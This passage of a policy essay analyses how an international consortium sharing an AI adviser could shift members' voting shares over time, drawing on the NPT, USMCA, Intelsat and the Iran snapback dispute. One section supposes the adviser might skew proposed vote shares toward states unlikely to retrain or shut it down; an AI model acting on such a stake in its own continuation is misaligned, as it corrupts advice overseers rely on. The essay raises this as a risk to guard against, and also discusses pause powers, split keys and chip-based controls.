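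In *Arms-control treaties*, Delcoigne, Rossi and Veenendaal distinguish reviewing a treaty from revising it. The review clause that AlBanai proposed for regional seats on the Security Council would only let members assess whether adjustments are necessary. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, also hold regular reviews. When du Preez wrote *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the last two review cycles had ended without consensus, and the treaty remained in force unchanged.

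A review still gives newcomers a date on which the founders must hear their case. This is useful if the founders need something from the newcomers at that time, such as money for a new model.

### Recalculation unless members suspend it

Now suppose that shares follow the measure every year unless members with two thirds of the votes suspend the recalculation. Suppose also that the newcomers' measured share rises by 4.5 percentage points a year, from zero to 45%.

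At the founding, A, B and C together have 75% of the votes, which is enough to suspend the recalculation. No group can suspend it without A, because the other four founders have only 60%. The next table shows how the founders' votes fall if they let the recalculation go ahead.

| Recalculations completed | A, B and C together | All five founders | Who can still suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100% | The three largest, or all five |
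| 2 | 68.3% | 91.0% | The three largest, or all five |
| 3 | 64.9% | 86.5% | All five, but not the three largest alone |
| 7 | 51.4% | 68.5% | All five |
| 8 | 48.0% | 64.0% | Not even all five |

The three largest founders would therefore have to act early. If they suspended the first recalculation, their combined 75% would stay frozen and they could suspend it again every year. The treaty could prevent this by weighting votes on suspension by the latest measured shares. The three could not then renew the suspension once their combined measured share fell below two thirds.

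A higher threshold for suspending the recalculation would also help, but not enough. At 80%, the three largest founders could no longer suspend it, but A and any three others still could. No percentage would stop all five founders in the first year, because they have all the votes and all stand to lose shares. Suspension must therefore also require consent from members who would not lose shares, such as half of those whose shares would rise.

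Those members might refuse to suspend the recalculation even when the figures were plainly wrong. To address this, the treaty could let a panel of statisticians correct figures but not stop the recalculation.

### Founding shares that expire

Another clause would replace the founding shares with the measured shares after ten years, unless members with 85% of the votes agreed to an extension. The power to block a change would become the power to block an extension, so A or B could let the newcomers in by refusing to extend the old shares. But all five founders would lose from the change, so they might well agree to extend. An extension should therefore require the newcomers' consent too.

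The choice of fallback matters as much as the date. If the fallback were one vote per state, the founders would drop to five of 20 votes, or 25%. If the whole treaty lapsed, nobody would have a vote, and the adviser would remain with whoever had the machines, probably A. A could therefore demand better terms as the date approached.

The USMCA, the trade treaty between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has such a fallback. It ends after 16 years unless each party confirms that it wants to continue (text in *How Exactly Will the New NAFTA's Sunset Clause Work?*). Canada and Mexico wanted to renew it for 16 years, but the United States declined in July 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form*). The three countries will now review the treaty every year. It will expire in 2036 unless they agree to extend it (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend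 key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026). The United States has the largest economy of the three and probably the least to fear from expiry, so each review gives it another chance to press for changes.

The NPT also began with a limited term of 25 years. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) attributes the limit to uncertainty about how the treaty would divide its gains. States that are unsure who will benefit can agree for a limited time, learn from experience and renegotiate.

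When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's term ended in 1995, members could have chosen rolling extensions of two kinds. Under what *Networked Nonproliferation* calls a "green-light" extension, the treaty would have ended after each period unless members voted to continue it. Under a "red-light" extension, it would have continued unless they voted to stop it. The United States wanted to make the treaty permanent. Its European allies had dropped their opposition, which left the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to lead the resistance. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, the members made the treaty permanent after the American delegation outmanoeuvred the others. The expiry date had given the dissatisfied states leverage only once, and they were not united enough to keep it.

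The term "sunset clause" can also mean a rule that keeps obligations in force after a member leaves, which is almost the opposite of expiry. The European Parliament's *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022) criticises the 20-year clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty, for burdening future policymakers. A consortium might still want such a clause to bar a departing founder from using the shared model for 20 years.

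### A cap and reserved votes

If no member could hold more than 30% of the votes and the other founders shared A's excess equally, the founders would have 30, 22.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 12.5%. A would keep its veto, and C and D would each gain one because they would now be above 15%. A cap meant to restrain A would therefore increase the number of founders with a veto from two to four.

The cap would have to be 15% or lower to stop any single member from vetoing a decision that needs 85% of the votes. Five members with 15% each would have only 75% of the votes, so such a cap could not work until the consortium had at least seven voting members. Intelsat prevented such vetoes differently, by letting a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their investment.

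With 45% of the votes reserved for newcomers, it is also unclear whether the 85% refers to all votes or only to those that members already hold. If it refers to all votes, even the five founders together could not amend the treaty until newcomers held another 30%. If it refers only to votes in use, A's 22 points out of 55 still give it 40% in the early years, unless the cap applies.

Votes reserved for new members also don't change the founders' shares until a country joins. Under BRICS's *Agreement on the New Development Bank*, the five founders subscribed $50 billion of the bank's $100 billion authorised capital in equal parts and left the rest to be subscribed later. Admitting a country takes a special majority, which the bank's *Terms, Conditions and Procedures for the Admission of New Members* (2017) defines as the support of four of the five founders and two thirds of the votes. Any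 two founders can therefore keep a country out. By May 2025, almost ten years after the bank began, four countries had joined, according to the bank. Its governors have also admitted Uruguay, Uzbekistan and Colombia as prospective members.

A treaty could give every state that meets published conditions the right to join. The founders would then have to admit some states they distrust, which is serious when membership includes access to a powerful adviser.

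A weaker privilege is a fixed number of extra votes. Each founder of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has 600, according to an AIIB filing. As the total number of votes grows, these extra votes make up a smaller percentage of it, without anyone having to agree to the change.

### What to measure

The clauses that work automatically all depend on the measure. The table uses invented figures for the same 20 members.

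| Measure | Founders' combined share | Whom it favours | How a member could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | Populous states | Overcount its residents |
| Use of the adviser | 80% | Rich states with many users | Ask needless questions |
| Contribution | 70% | Rich states | Overvalue what it supplies |
| Equal votes per state | 25% | Small states | Recruit friendly members |

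The consortium's agreed measure could combine equal shares with shares based on contribution. If it divided a third of the votes equally and two thirds by contribution, the founders would receive about 8.3 points from the equal part and 46.7 from the other, or 55% in total. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three voting options for a joint AI project, which are a similar mixture modelled on the IMF and the World Bank, consensus, and a simple majority with one vote per state.

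Population is the hardest of these to change quickly, and outsiders can check a census against other records. But allocating votes by population would give the founders only 20% here, so they would be unlikely to accept it. It would also let a government cast votes on behalf of people who had no say in choosing that government.

A member's use of the adviser is easier to inflate. If votes depended on the number of questions asked, a member could run a simple program to ask millions of trivial ones. Charging for each question would discourage this, but it would discourage large founders less if the consortium returned its income to members in proportion to their founding shares. If A and E each spent $100 on needless questions, A would get $40 back and E only $10, so A, the largest founder, would pay the least for extra votes.

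Cash contributions are simple to count, but chips, electricity and data centres need a valuation. A founder that supplied a $10 billion data centre might persuade the others to credit it with $15 billion. The treaty would need an independent valuer whom the largest contributors could not dismiss.

Equal votes can't be miscounted, but the balance of power depends on who joins. With four newcomers, the five founders would hold five of nine votes, or 55.6%. With fifteen, they would hold 25%. A rich founder could pay the fees of small states that vote with it and block other states from joining.

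Koremenos's 2001 model suggests that it would be hard to measure how much each member has gained from the adviser and give more votes to those that gained least. In the model, renegotiation is less valuable when there is a lot of "noise", meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If a member's economy grew by 4% in a year, nobody could say with much confidence how much of that growth came from the adviser's answers.

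### Asking the adviser to propose the shares

The members could also ask the adviser itself to propose a fair division of shares. It could compare thousands of formulas, predict which members would accept each one, and detect false figures in national statistics. But it could not calculate how much weight population should have relative to money, because that is a choice about whose claims matter more.

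Members would also have reason to distrust the adviser's answer. The founders would have chosen how to train it while they had all the votes, and they might have biased its judgment in their favour, even unintentionally. Forethought's draft treaty would rule out an AI that is loyal to a single country. Such a rule would help only if newcomers could verify compliance, and a bias in how a system weighs claims to votes may be much subtler than loyalty.

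The adviser might also have a stake in the result, since the members decide when to retrain it or switch it off. It is uncertain whether such a system would care about this, but members who could not rule it out would have to consider that its proposal might favour states likely to leave it alone. Removing the countries' names from the data would not help much, because the adviser could easily recognise country A from its size.

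Giving the adviser tasks that people can check would be safer. It could look for errors in the figures and show its evidence to statisticians from several countries. Members could also agree on the measure first and use the adviser only to apply it. Members might still disagree about whether a very persuasive argument was correct.

### Consent in advance

If every new set of shares needed ratification, one legislature could delay them for years, as the US Congress did with the IMF reform of 2010. The founders' legislatures could avoid this by approving the measure used to set shares, and the rule for recalculating them, when they ratify the founding treaty. Later changes would then apply the treaty without amending it, as updates to the population figures used in EU Council votes do.

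A legislature can approve a voting formula in advance, but it may be unwilling or legally unable to promise unknown sums decades ahead. The treaty should therefore let votes change even if a member has not yet approved its new payment. Delaying their own payments would then not let founders stop other members' shares from rising. A newcomer could receive its extra votes once it had paid for them. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank similarly suspends the votes attached to shares when payment is overdue.

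The treaty could also allow provisional application, in which governments put the new shares into effect as soon as they agree on them, while their legislatures consider ratification. It would have to specify beforehand whether the old shares would return if B's legislature refused two years later, and whether decisions taken in the meantime would still be valid. I would let the decisions stand, since reversing two years of rulings on what the adviser may answer could be dangerous. Legislatures might reasonably object that the change was already in use before they had approved it.

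Share changes also need their own article, so that members cannot tie them to an unrelated amendment. The drawback is that packages can help win over a reluctant state, as Poland's transition did in the EU. Repealing the article should require the consent of most members that would lose from the repeal, including members without votes. If 85% of the votes were enough, A, B and two other founders could delete the recalculation rule before any newcomer had a vote.

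### Would the founders sign?

A might prefer to build an adviser alone rather than join a consortium that will reduce A's share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that gives every member of its executive council a veto. It acknowledges that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests.

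Research on treaty design gives some grounds for optimism. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines a random sample of treaties registered with the UN and finds that the typical agreement has a limited duration, as do more than 80% of economic agreements. Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) describes time limits as insurance. States use them more when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and might not sign a treaty without one if they expect circumstances to alter their benefits.

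These figures show that states often accept an end date, but they do not show that the strongest states will accept fewer votes. The average agreement in the sample does not create an international organisation, so the figures are weak evidence about voting shares. Koremenos also expects powerful states to demand weighted votes before they pay a disproportionate share of the costs.

Uncertainty could still help founders agree on a recalculation rule. The paper on chip rules suggests that states might accept an arrangement that could hurt one of them if they are unsure which one. In the invented consortium, E might expect to grow and C might fear decline, so both could want the rule. A founder certain of staying far ahead doesn't need insurance against decline, but the others could offer it early control, as Europe did at Intelsat, or a slow transition. If it can build the adviser without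 them and wants no partners, they have no convincing reply to its refusal.

### Safety decisions while votes are changing

Suppose that pausing the adviser after a dangerous answer takes two thirds of the votes. At the founding, A, B and C together could order a pause. After three yearly recalculations they would need another member's support, and after ten years even all five founders together would need the support of newcomers holding almost 12% of the votes. States that had only just begun to benefit from the adviser might be reluctant to stop it.

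The treaty could keep urgent safety powers separate from the shares. Any three members could order a 30-day pause, whatever their shares, and existing restrictions could stay in force until two thirds voted to lift them. Members could abuse the pause, for example to win concessions in a trade dispute, so the treaty would need to limit how often the same states could use it.

Less frequent recalculation would also give safety staff a more stable set of governments to work with. But governments would have much more reason to fight each of two 22.5-point changes than each of ten 4.5-point changes. Freezing the shares during an emergency would give states due to lose votes a reason to declare emergencies, unless each freeze ended automatically after a few months. None of these rules can ensure that the states gaining votes are as careful as those losing them.

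### If the largest founder ignores the clause

The dispute over UN sanctions on Iran shows how powerful states can resist an automatic rule after it takes effect. The Security Council lifted the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal, but included a "snapback" rule. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that the rule was deliberately designed so that permanent members could not veto the sanctions' return.

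Britain, France and Germany reported a breach in August 2025. The Council then voted on two drafts to keep the sanctions lifted, and each received four of the nine votes it needed, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China argued that the three European countries had lost the right to use the mechanism, and in March 2026 they still denied that anyone had validly activated it, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records.

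Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they could obstruct the bodies that monitor them. By September 2026 the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, and that month they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every state.

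A could use the same tactic in the consortium. If appointing the official who calculates the shares took 85% of the votes, A could leave the post empty. The treaty could keep the previous official in office until members chose a successor, and apply the latest published figures if no new ones appeared. A might still refuse to recognise the result and go on running the adviser under the old shares.

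Shared physical control is the strongest reply. If the consortium split the encrypted model among its founders, as in Forethought's plan, four of the five would have to agree to unlock it, so any two could block it. Special chips might also help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules. The consortium could set the chips to stop working unless enough members regularly renewed their approval. The paper concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security, and a state with the chips on its own territory would have time and money to attack them.

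If only the founders held keys, they would have a power that changing the votes would not remove. Newcomers with 45% of the votes still could not stop the adviser, so members would have to redistribute the keys along with the votes. If all 20 members held keys and 14 had to agree to keep the adviser running, any seven could shut it down, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the shares.

Physical control also protects only the shared system. A might copy the model while it was unlocked for use, or train another in secret. If A could run an equally good adviser alone, neither the treaty nor the keys would give the others a convincing way to enforce their new shares. They could withhold chips or close their markets, but this would put pressure on A only while it needed those chips or markets.
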